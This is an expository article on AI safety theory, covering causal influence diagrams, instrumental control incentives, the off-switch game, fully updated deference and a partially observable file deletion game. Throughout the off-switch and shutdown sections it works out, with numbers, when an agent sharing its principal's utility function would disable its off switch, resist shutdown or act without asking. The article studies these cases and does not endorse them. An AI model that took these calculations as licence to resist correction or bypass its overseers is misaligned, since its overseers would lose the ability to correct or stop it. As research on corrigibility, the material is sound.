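# Instrumental incentives of an AI agent that shares its principal's utility function

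## Influence diagrams, incentives and a shared utility function

A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. Economists use the two words for clients and their lawyers, or shareholders and their managers. In AI safety research, the agent is an AI system and the principal is whoever it serves. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

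Most worries about an AI agent's instrumental incentives start from a mismatch between its utility function and its principal's. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, observes that designers can seldom define success at an open-ended task with perfect accuracy, and that a system with an imperfect objective may have an incentive to ignore a shutdown instruction or prevent anyone from giving it.

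An agent with exactly its principal's utility function still has some instrumental incentives. To reach its goal, it has to be running, it needs resources and information, and it sometimes needs a person to agree, so it values these things for what they lead to. Separating the question of whether such an incentive exists from whether it harms the principal requires a definition of "incentive" that doesn't refer to good or bad intentions, and causal influence diagrams provide one.

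### The diagram

An influence diagram is a network of nodes joined by arrows. Decision analysts developed it to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead assume an agent that already chooses well, and use the diagram to work out what the agent has reason to learn and to influence. This requires every arrow to represent a causal effect, and a diagram that meets this requirement is called a causal influence diagram.

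An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a utility node for a quantity the agent maximises, and a chance node for any other variable. An arrow from a variable into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum.

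*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake and has the user's fitness as its utility. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the system observes only the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has arrows from activity to step count, from step count to the recommendation (the information link), and from both activity and the recommendation to fitness.

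The graph specifies only the nodes and the arrows between them. A model adds, for every node except the decision, a function that determines the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and some background randomness. The decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A policy is optimal if it yields the highest expected utility in the model. Many different models can have the same graph.

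### Information, control and the instrumental control incentive

Value of information is the older idea; Ronald Howard defined it in 1966. A variable X has value of information if the best expected utility the agent can attain is higher with an information link from X to the decision than without it. In the fitness example, the step count has value of information, but an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone has none, because the system already sees the step count. The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, since no agent can observe the result of a choice before making it.

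Value of control is the counterpart for influence. Let the agent choose its policy and also, by fiat, choose how X behaves. X has positive value of control if the agent can then attain more than before:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

Here π is a policy, U is total utility and g is the new rule the agent has imposed on X. The user's physical activity has value of control for the calorie recommender, because the recommender would do better if it could make people exercise. But the diagram has no path from the recommendation to activity, so the system can't do this. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object to value of control as an account of incentives for this reason. By its standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could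 bring that about.

The instrumental control incentive keeps only the variables that the agent can both influence and gain or lose by. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, a hypothetical inside a hypothetical. Write $X_d$ for the value X would have taken had the agent made some other decision d. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when X takes that value while everything else, the agent's actual decision included, stays as the policy has it. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, the agent can find itself in some situation, with observations $pa_D$, in which some alternative decision d gives

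$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa_D\,]$$

Suppose the agent acts optimally, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had acted otherwise. If this changes expected utility, the agent achieves or forgoes some utility through its effect on X.

### The key

Take an agent outside a locked room. It can fetch a key at a cost of 1, or stay put at no cost. With the key it gains access to the room, and access is worth 10. One arrow runs from the decision to access and another from access to utility. A third runs straight from the decision to utility, because the trip costs the same whatever comes of it. Crossing what the agent does with how access turns out gives four payoffs:

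| | Access as if the agent had fetched the key | Access as if the agent had stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches and pays 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Agent stays and pays nothing | 10 | 0 |

Only the utilities 9 and 0 can actually occur, so the optimal policy is to fetch. The nested counterfactual for d = stay is the cell with −1, where the agent makes the trip and loses utility by doing so, but access takes the value it would have had without the trip. Since −1 differs from 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on access. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, illustrates the calculation by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through access and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the access copy changes utility, the incentive exists.

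An agent that could give itself access without making the trip would stay put and get the utility of 10 in the table, which is 1 more than it can actually get. The value of control on access is therefore 1. Losing the access it gains from the trip would lower the agent's utility by 10.

One could add a node for possession of the key between the decision and access. Nobody in the example values possessing the key for its own sake, but the incentive on possession is the same as on access because the same 10 units of utility depend on it. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) makes the general point, in a procedure for building influence diagrams, that a variable that contributes no value of its own may still matter instrumentally through its causal effects.

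The example also shows why the arrows must be causal. Fetching always leads to access, so someone who only recorded what happens under each policy could write utility as a function of the decision alone, 9 for fetching and 0 for staying, and leave out the arrow from access to utility. That diagram would fit the records perfectly, but it would no longer show the incentive on access. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams, which predict the same distributions, to show that weaker notions of causality give the wrong control incentives.

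### The theorem

To find out whether such an incentive is possible one need not know any payoffs. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

To prove that the path is necessary, suppose there is none. Then either no directed path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to utility, since two such paths would together form the missing one. If none leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so $X_d$ equals X and substituting it changes nothing. If none leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals U for every setting of the background randomness and every policy,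 so the two expectations in the definition are equal. Carey extends the argument to show that a set of variables can carry the incentive only if at least one of its members lies on a path from decision to utility.

To prove the converse, it is enough to construct, for any graph that has the path, one model in which the incentive exists. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every node along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is instead held at the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the later nodes on the path copy that 0 and utility is 0. Expected utility is therefore 1 without the change to X and 0 with it, so the incentive exists.

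Saying that the graph "admits" an incentive means only that the incentive occurs in some model with those arrows. If access to the room is worth nothing, there is no incentive on access, even though the arrows are the same. In practice, the theorem is most useful for ruling incentives out, because no choice of numbers can produce the incentive where the path is missing.

A path also doesn't show how strong an incentive is or which way it points. If access is worth 0.5 instead of 10, the agent stays put, because the trip costs 1. The definition still reports an incentive on access, since having access without the trip would raise the payoff from 0 to 0.5. An incentive in this technical sense therefore doesn't predict that the agent will act on it. The problem with direction appears when the original numbers are restored and the cost of the trip has its own node. Holding that cost at what it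 would have been had the agent stayed raises the payoff from 9 to 10. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on the cost as well, though the cost is a drawback of the plan and access is its purpose. Carey has a stricter notion, intent, that separates the two. In one version, the agent intends its effect on a variable if the optimal policy, without that effect, would do no better than some inferior policy. Fetching without access yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from staying, so the agent intends access. Fetching without the cost yields 10, so it does not intend the cost. The graphical condition for intent is the same directed path, so the arrows alone can't distinguish means from drawbacks.

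The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects. If the agent tracks mud down the corridor every time it fetches the key, but no arrow leads from the mud to utility, the agent has no control incentive on the mud. An agent may therefore cause harm even when the diagram shows no troubling control incentives.

Whether an influence diagram shows an incentive also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the agent. Carey considers a program that uses Q-learning, a method that learns a score for each action in each state and takes the highest-scoring action. If the modeller treats the whole program as one agent that maximises reward over two steps, the state of the world after the first step lies on the path from decision to reward. But if the agent is only the inner routine that picks the highest score, that state is not on the path and counts as a side effect. The machine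 is physically the same in both cases, and any harmful influence it has on that state may be just as finely tuned to its objective. This is a weakness of the method, because a finding of "no incentive" is only as reliable as the diagram used to reach it.

### Whose utility it is

The key example doesn't specify whose utility the utility node represents. If it is the principal's, then the principal values access at 10 and the agent's trip at −1, and the agent maximises the sum because it shares the principal's utility function. The arrows and the four payoffs don't change, so the optimum is still 9, the nested counterfactual is still −1, and the incentive on access is the same. The incentive would also be the same size for a burglar who valued the contents of the room at 10.

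An agent's goal affects its incentives because it determines which variables have arrows into the utility node. If the principal has no use for the room, an agent that shares the principal's utility function has no reason to fetch the key. But if something the agent can influence serves the principal's goal, an agent that shares the goal has an incentive to control it *because* the goals match. In 2008, Steve Omohundro proposed that advanced AI systems would converge on survival and the acquisition of computing power as goals. Carey suggests viewing these as undesired instrumental control incentives. In the diagram, "the agent is still running" can replace "access". If a running agent does the principal some good, and the agent's decisions affect whether it keeps running, there is a complete path from those decisions through that variable to the utility node.

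### Three ways to share a function

To say that agent and principal share a utility function can mean several things, and they have different consequences.

In the simplest case, the agent and its principal have the same utility function and the same information. Both know that the door is locked, what the trip costs and what the room is worth. On reflection, they would make the same choice, except when options are tied.

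The principal and agent may instead have the same utility function but different information. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the door is already unlocked, while the principal walked past this morning and knows that it is. Fetching the key gives a certain 9, while staying gives 10 if the door is unlocked and 0 if it is locked, an average of 5. Given what it knows, the agent should fetch the key, but the principal would have it stay and collect 10. If the agent could check the door first, its expected utility would be 9.5, the average of 10 and 9. The value of information is therefore 0.5, and asking the principal is worthwhile if it lowers utility by less than that. In other cases, the agent may be better informed. If it knows the door is locked but the principal believes it is open and says "stay", obeying yields 0 and fetching the key yields 9 by the principal's own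 utility function.

The agent may also share the principal's utility function without yet knowing what it is. The principal may want the room opened, in which case access is worth 10, or may want it left alone, in which case access is worth −10, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Fetching the key has an expected payoff of −1 and staying has 0, so the agent stays. If it could learn the principal's preference first, it would fetch the key only if the principal wanted the room opened, and its expected payoff would be 4.5. Assistance games, in which a human and an AI system share a payoff that only the human knows at the start, have this form. In an influence diagram, the principal's preference becomes a chance node with an arrow into utility and no information link to the agent's decision. Formally, the preference is like any other private information, but it is unusual because almost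 anything the principal says or does is evidence about it.

As long as the agent can only learn that preference, the preference has value of information and no instrumental control incentive can arise on it. Adding an arrow from the agent's decision to the preference makes the preference an effect of the decision, so the definition of value of information no longer applies to it. The arrow also creates a path from the decision through the preference to utility, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive to influence the preference it was supposed to learn.

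The analysis so far assumes that only the agent makes decisions. If the principal also acts, the diagram has to represent the principal as a chance node with fixed patterns of response, and this simplification can fail. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues point out that other parties may adapt to a change in what the agent knows or controls, and that extra information can then lower expected utility. For example, an adversary who learns that you are better informed becomes more cautious. Two parties who share a utility function are guaranteed to avoid this loss if they plan jointly, because their plan can ignore the extra information, but they have no such guarantee if they plan separately.

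### The reassuring argument

A natural reply is that nobody has grounds to complain about these incentives. An agent with its principal's utility function does have incentives to gain access, stay switched on and gather resources, but it acts on them only when doing so raises expected utility, as measured by the principal's utility function. On this argument, the principal would have ranked the same options by the same function and chosen the same one, so the agent uses only means the principal would have used.

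The reasoning is valid. The agent and principal have the same utility function and beliefs, so maximizing expected utility leads them to the same option. But the argument is about harm, and the incentives remain. In the example with the key, the gap between 9 and −1 is unchanged, and the principal would have fetched the key too. The argument also rests on four assumptions.

The first is equal information. If the agent and the principal have different beliefs, their searches can reach different results, as they did at the unlocked door. This does not always hurt the principal, because an agent that knows more will tend to choose better by the principal's own standard, and a principal who learned what it knew would agree. The difference is a problem when the agent is the one who is mistaken, or when the principal cannot tell a better-informed agent from a mistaken one.

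The argument also assumes that the principal's preferences are fixed. Suppose the shared function gives 10 whenever the principal ends up with whatever the principal then wants. Fetching the key still nets 9. If the agent can also persuade the principal to prefer the corridor, and doing so subtracts 0.5 from utility, the agent will prefer this option because it nets 9.5. By the principal's original preferences, it is worth −0.5. The functions match perfectly, but "what the principal would have chosen" no longer has a definite meaning, because the answer depends on whether the principal is asked before or after the conversation.

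The argument also assumes that the agent's utility function matches the principal's exactly. This is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, because designers can seldom define success accurately. Suppose the agent's function agrees with the principal's on access and effort but omits damage to the building, and the agent can force the door for an effort of 0.5. Forcing the door then gives the agent a utility of 9.5, compared with 9 for using the key. If the broken door lowers the principal's utility by 20, the principal ends up at −10.5 instead of 9. The incentive to gain access, which was harmless while the functions matched exactly, now leads to a loss larger than the value of the room.

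Finally, the argument assumes that the principal does not value making the decision themselves. Many people would rather choose whether to open the room than find it open, even if they would have opened it. If the utility function scores only access and cost, acting unasked scores the same as asking first when asking is free, and higher when asking has any cost. Adding a term for who made the choice can fix this. The diagram then has a new path from the agent's decision through "who decides" to utility, which gives the agent an instrumental reason to leave the choice with the principal.

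## The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated Omohundro's argument about survival with a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. If its owner values the coffee at 10 and the robot shares her utility function, staying on long enough to fetch it is worth 10 to both of them.

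The argument leaves out why anyone would press the switch. An owner who reaches for it has probably noticed a problem, perhaps that the robot is about to knock over a child on its way to the counter. If the robot has her utility function but lacks her knowledge, her reaching for the switch is evidence that the errand is worth less to her than the robot had thought. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally models when this evidence gives an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone.

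### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. In an assistance game, the human and the AI share a utility function, but only the human knows it at the start. Early papers call such games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises the design in three principles taken from Russell: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

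An agent that is uncertain about its utility function but can never learn more about it behaves exactly as if its goal were the probability-weighted average of the candidate utility functions. The uncertainty affects its behavior only when it can still learn something, and in the off-switch game it can learn only from whether the human presses the switch.

### Three moves

The agent is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U but cannot write down her utility function for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over U. The agent moves first. It can act without waiting for the human, which gives both a payoff of U, or switch itself off, which gives both 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it, for a payoff of U, or switch the agent off, for a payoff of 0.

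A rational human who knows U lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U, which the agent would get by acting, and never less than 0, which it would get by switching itself off. Both comparisons survive averaging over the agent's uncertainty, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

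The inequality is strict if the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If the agent would otherwise have acted, it gains by deferring because the human prevents harmful actions. The expected gain is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss in those cases. If the agent would otherwise have switched itself off, it gains the expected benefit of the good actions that the human allows.

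Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1.

| Agent's move | If U = +10 (probability 0.9) | If U = −10 (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The agent is 90% sure that the action is good, but deferring to the human still raises its expected utility from 8 to 9. The difference of 1 is the value of the human's information about U. The agent also keeps an instrumental control incentive on whether the action goes ahead, because if it deferred but the action went ahead as it would have had the agent bypassed the human, expected utility would fall back to 8. The agent still has a reason to influence whether it keeps running, and in this game that is a reason to leave the human in control of the switch.

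All this depends on a connection between the press and U. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, waiting would yield an average of 4 instead of 8, and the agent would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this connection as the main difference between their model and earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down without interfering. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a utility function so that an agent would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best this made the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off, whereas the uncertain agent has a reason to do neither.

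### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human choose wrongly with probability p, whichever way U turns out. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − p, which contributes 9(1 − p) to the average, and lets a bad one through with probability p, which subtracts p. Deferring is worth

$$9(1-p) - p \;=\; 9 - 10p$$

and acting is still worth 8. The agent prefers to act once p exceeds 0.1. It has the human's utility function and no private purpose, but it disables the switch because it expects her to misuse it, by her own standards, slightly too often.

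The threshold equals the probability that the agent's own best guess is wrong, and this holds whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. An agent that thinks the action is good with probability q expects to get 10(2q − 1) by acting and 10(q − p) by deferring, so it acts when the human's error rate, p, is greater than its own, 1 − q.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the restriction to particular distributions. For any belief about U and any pattern of human error, they found that five numbers settle the choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of the two cases. Acting beats deferring exactly when

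$$P(U \ge 0)\,P(\text{error}\mid U \ge 0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U \ge 0] \;>\; P(U<0)\,P(\text{correct}\mid U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]$$

The left side is the benefit lost when the human vetoes good actions, and the right side is the harm averted when she vetoes bad ones. A human who approves too readily but never vetoes a good action gives the agent no reason to bypass her, because the left side is zero. Even if she approves everything, deferring is worth 8, the same as acting. Only wrongful vetoes give the agent a reason to bypass her. If they are her only fault, the agent in the example acts without deferring once she vetoes more than one in nine good actions.

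Benavoli and colleagues object that this model unrealistically represents an erring human as minimising her own utility, and that the agent never learns her preferences from her behaviour. The first objection has little effect on the inequality, because with only two options, choosing wrongly is the same as choosing the minimum. The second matters more. In their own version, the human sends the agent information about her preferences and the agent fits a model to it. They prove that if she is only boundedly rational, the agent stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function. A system that produces a single best estimate of what she wants, as standard neural networks do, fails this condition. They also show that if she is forced to choose between options she finds incomparable, and so answers differently on different days, she looks boundedly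 rational to the agent. By the arithmetic above, an agent that counts such reversals as mistakes has less reason to defer to her.

In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, and an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

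where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what her interventions would cost if they were random. The first is what they are worth because they track U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task and a passenger whose choices hardly track anything, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

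Designers could strengthen an agent's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but in a simulation by the same authors, this also lowered the value the agent produced. The simulated agent got a noisy reading of each customer's preferences, and expected utility was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct statistical inference from that reading. The loss from exaggerated uncertainty was steeper the more actions the agent had to choose from.

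### Repeated rounds and the cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, changed the game's other assumptions one at a time. They first let it run for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, a, which is worth −1 each time, and b, which is worth +1. The agent proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. If there were only one round, the agent would comply, because it would have learned from the order that a is bad. With 99 rounds left, however, it can expect to get more than the 0 it would get from shutting down if it does nothing this round and proposes b in the next, so it ignores the order. An easy fix is to give the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent running. If she says "shut down" when she could have said "wait", the agent can infer that none of its other actions is worth staying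 on for.

Long plans are harder for people to judge than single actions, so human error probably grows with the length of the plan the agent submits for approval. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking the human only small questions that she can answer reliably, but the agent then has to ask more of them. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. In the running example, deferring to a human who never errs yields 1 more unit of utility than acting. If the demand on her attention lowers utility by more than 1 per question, the agent acts without asking, which also maximizes the shared utility function, because she bears that loss. If each question lowers utility by 0.5, the agent asks only if her error rate is below 5%.

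Competition can also give an agent more to lose by waiting. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer when several of them interact. An agent may expect to lose its opportunity if it waits while a rival acts without consulting anyone, so two agents that would each defer if alone may both act immediately.

Most of these failures are mild. Freedman and Gleave observe that the agents in their examples tend to pause, gather information or choose a cautious alternative, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that prompted the shutdown order. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

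### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, because an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide whether to act. In the running example, suppose the agent can find out U at no cost once it is safe from interruption. It then acts if U is positive and stops if U is negative, which is worth 9, while deferring is worth 9 − 10p. If the human ever errs, the agent prefers to disable the switch and investigate.

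Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to Russell's group at Berkeley by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. In the example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one. It starts to act mostly on the first, then sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It infers that the first function is wrong and now considers the other two equally likely. No outcome does well on both, so a compromise would score poorly on whichever is true. The programmers know which is true and would do reasonably well if left to themselves. If the compromise were worth 4 and the programmers' own efforts 6, the AI would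 do better to shut down than to compromise.

But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which utility function is true, and then optimise that one. If a capable, well-informed AI can achieve 10 this way, it has a reason to resist shutdown, which yields only 6. Designers cannot solve this by making the AI believe that it will never learn the true function. The AI defers only because it thinks that human behaviour tracks that function, and if so, it can learn about the function by watching people. An AI that thought its uncertainty could never be resolved would optimise the average of the candidate functions instead of deferring.

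A milder version of the same process can happen without evasion. If the human errs 5% of the time and the agent is 90% confident in an action, acting is worth 8 and deferring 8.5. Once the agent has learned enough to be 99% confident about a similar action, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, because the agent is now less likely to be wrong than the human, whose error rate has not changed.

The mathematics implies that the agent's deference fades as it learns, but whether this harms anyone depends on what it has learned. If its conclusions are right, it now serves the principal better by acting than by asking, and she loses only whatever value she placed on being asked. Arbital concedes that a starting distribution that reliably led a powerful AI to our real values would already solve most of the alignment problem, and that shutdown would then hardly matter, but objects that nobody knows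 how to write such a distribution. If the one we write leads the AI to a wrong utility function, then after updating it has the same reasons to resist correction as an AI that started with that function. If it can foresee where its learning will end, it has those reasons even before it updates.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain of learning people's actual preferences. The game's derivation excludes both possibilities by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, so free information never has negative value for it, and that it takes the human's press to reveal the true sign of U. Neither assumption follows from the shared utility function.

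### When the model of the principal is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out the effect of a programming error in the AI's utility formula. In his examples, the human recommends actions and the AI decides whether to follow. One action is worth 1 and the other is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI uses 2 + 52θ instead.

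The faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever θ is and whatever the human says about it. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game as a whole is a loss for her. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the command is evidence about θ and the faulty AI prefers to continue for every value of θ.

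If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can make the game worth 0.9 by recommending the safe action first and ordering a shutdown if the AI disregards her. This fails if the AI finds a route that avoids the point where she could give the order. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes the correctly programmed version shut down as well, so the game is worth nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour slightly reduces the AI's reward, but fails if the detour slightly increases it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes.

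In these examples, the agent maximises a different utility function from its principal's in the 10% of cases that cause the trouble. They therefore do not show an agent that shares her utility function refusing to be switched off to her detriment. A mistaken prior produces the same effect less visibly. The agent may have the right formula for every value of θ, but if it gives the true value no probability, no evidence will lead it to that value, and in practice it pursues somebody else's preferences. Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it stays convinced, because it can attribute the request to a bias against admitting your plain tastes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly limits its argument that human override disadvantages an AI. The argument applies to an agent that treats its goal as settled, but fails for one with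 well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of humans as the source of its objective.

The principal sees the same refusal whether the agent is rightly overruling a confused order or has a sign error. In both cases the agent has calculated that continuing is better, and it will report that it is acting in her interest. Carey points out that checking the agent's predictions doesn't always distinguish the two cases either. An AI that mistakenly treats two different actions as one can predict the human's choices perfectly during a trial period and then always perform the wrong action afterwards.

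### What the shutdown problem requires

Some of this disagreement is about what designers should aim for. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. By his standard, the agent that overrules a human who errs 11% of the time fails, although it maximises her expected utility.

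Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers that standard too demanding for the argument it usually supports, which is that people could not stop an AI from causing an existential catastrophe. They could stop it if it obeyed shutdown requests whenever its actions would lead to such a catastrophe, even if it disobeyed in other circumstances. He also distinguishes what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers after someone asks it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request should change an agent's estimate of what will happen if it continues.

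The running example supports his claim. Before any request, the agent expects +8 from acting. If a human with a 5% error rate tells it to stop, the probability that the action is harmful rises from 10% to about 68%, and the expected value of continuing drops to about −3.6. If the human's error rate is 20%, the agent still expects +3.8 and continues. However, when the potential harm is large enough, the agent does better to obey even a human who often errs. Suppose the action is worth +10 except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is worth −5,000. Without a request to stop, the agent expects about +5 and acts. If a human who is wrong 20% of the time tells it to stop, the chance of disaster rises only to about 0.4%, but the expected value of continuing falls to about −10, so the agent complies.

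This works only if the agent gives the disaster some probability and counts it as a loss. A faulty prior would prevent the first, and a sign error the second. Thorstad replies that anyone who assumes an agent so confused about human preferences, or so indifferent to them, has to defend the assumption, and that the difficulty of perfect alignment doesn't establish it. He also warns that strictness has drawbacks. For example, some researchers train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. In a simple game where agents collect coins, these agents pick the length of the game at random, even when a longer game would yield far more coins.

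Benavoli and colleagues accept Thornley's three requirements but draw the opposite lesson from them. If an agent measures task value and obedience on one scale, a valuable enough task can outweigh an order to stop, so they give the order absolute priority over any amount of task value. This layered arrangement also matters for assistants that make themselves indispensable.

The running example shows when that priority is worthwhile. Suppose the human has a 20% error rate and the agent is 90% confident. Acting is worth 8 and deferring 7, so a rule of always deferring loses 1 if the agent's confidence is justified. If actions of this kind are good only half the time, acting is worth 0 and deferring 3, so the rule gains 3. A principal who puts the chance of such overconfidence above one in four should therefore want the rule. An agent that gave the possibility the same weight would be less than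 80% confident and would defer without any rule. The two camps disagree about whether designers can rely on the agent to doubt itself in this way, or must build in obedience because its beliefs may be faulty.

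## The file deletion game

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Real supervisors often know less than the system they supervise. Someone who asks a coding agent to clear a disk has usually not read the script it will run, and the agent may know little about her machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the model so that each side sees only part of the situation. It shows that an AI with the human's utility function may then act without waiting for her, even if she is perfectly rational.

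The AI has the same three moves as before, and acting without waiting counts as disabling the off switch. But before either side moves, a state of the world is drawn at random, and each side gets its own observation of it. The shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes through. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the joint plan for human and AI with the highest expected shared payoff.

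### Legacy code and modern code

The paper's main example is the file deletion game, in which a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, which is compatible with version 1.0, or modern code, which is compatible with version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it has. Running compatible code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, which runs faster. Modern code crashes version 1.0, for a payoff of -5. Legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for a payoff of -1. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

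| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 she expects the average of 3 and −5, which is −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0 she expects the average of −1 and 5, which is 2, so she lets it run.

These answers are sensible given what she knows, but both are wrong for legacy code. She blocks code worth 3 on version 1.0 and allows code worth −1 on version 2.0. An assistant that knows the code is legacy therefore expects −0.5 from asking and +1 from running it. It does better to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code.

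| State | Always ask | Ask only about modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | she stops it: 0 | it runs: +3 |
| 1.0, modern | she stops it: 0 | she stops it: 0 |
| 2.0, legacy | she allows it: −1 | it runs: −1 |
| 2.0, modern | she allows it: +5 | she allows it: +5 |
| Average | 4/4 = 1 | 7/4 |

No other plan does as well. Running the code only where it fits would give the highest average, 2, or a total of 8 over the four states. This is impossible because the assistant would have to ask about both types of code, and the woman, who can't see the code, would have to give different answers on the same version. The next highest total is 7, which requires the code to run in every state except the one worth −5. Modern code must then run on version 2.0 but not on 1.0, so the assistant has to ask about it and the woman has to refuse on 1.0. Legacy code must also run on 1.0, where she would refuse,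 so the assistant has to run it without asking.

In the fully observed game, the AI had a reason to bypass the human only because she might mistakenly veto an action she should allow. Here, even a human who makes no mistakes always vetoes good legacy code, because she can't tell it from modern code.

### Whoever knows more can decide

The difficulty arises because each side knows something the other needs. Garber and colleagues call the AI's observations redundant if they add no information about the state beyond what the human has observed. They prove that there is then an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits. If the human's observations are redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits. Both results can hold even if neither party knows the whole state.

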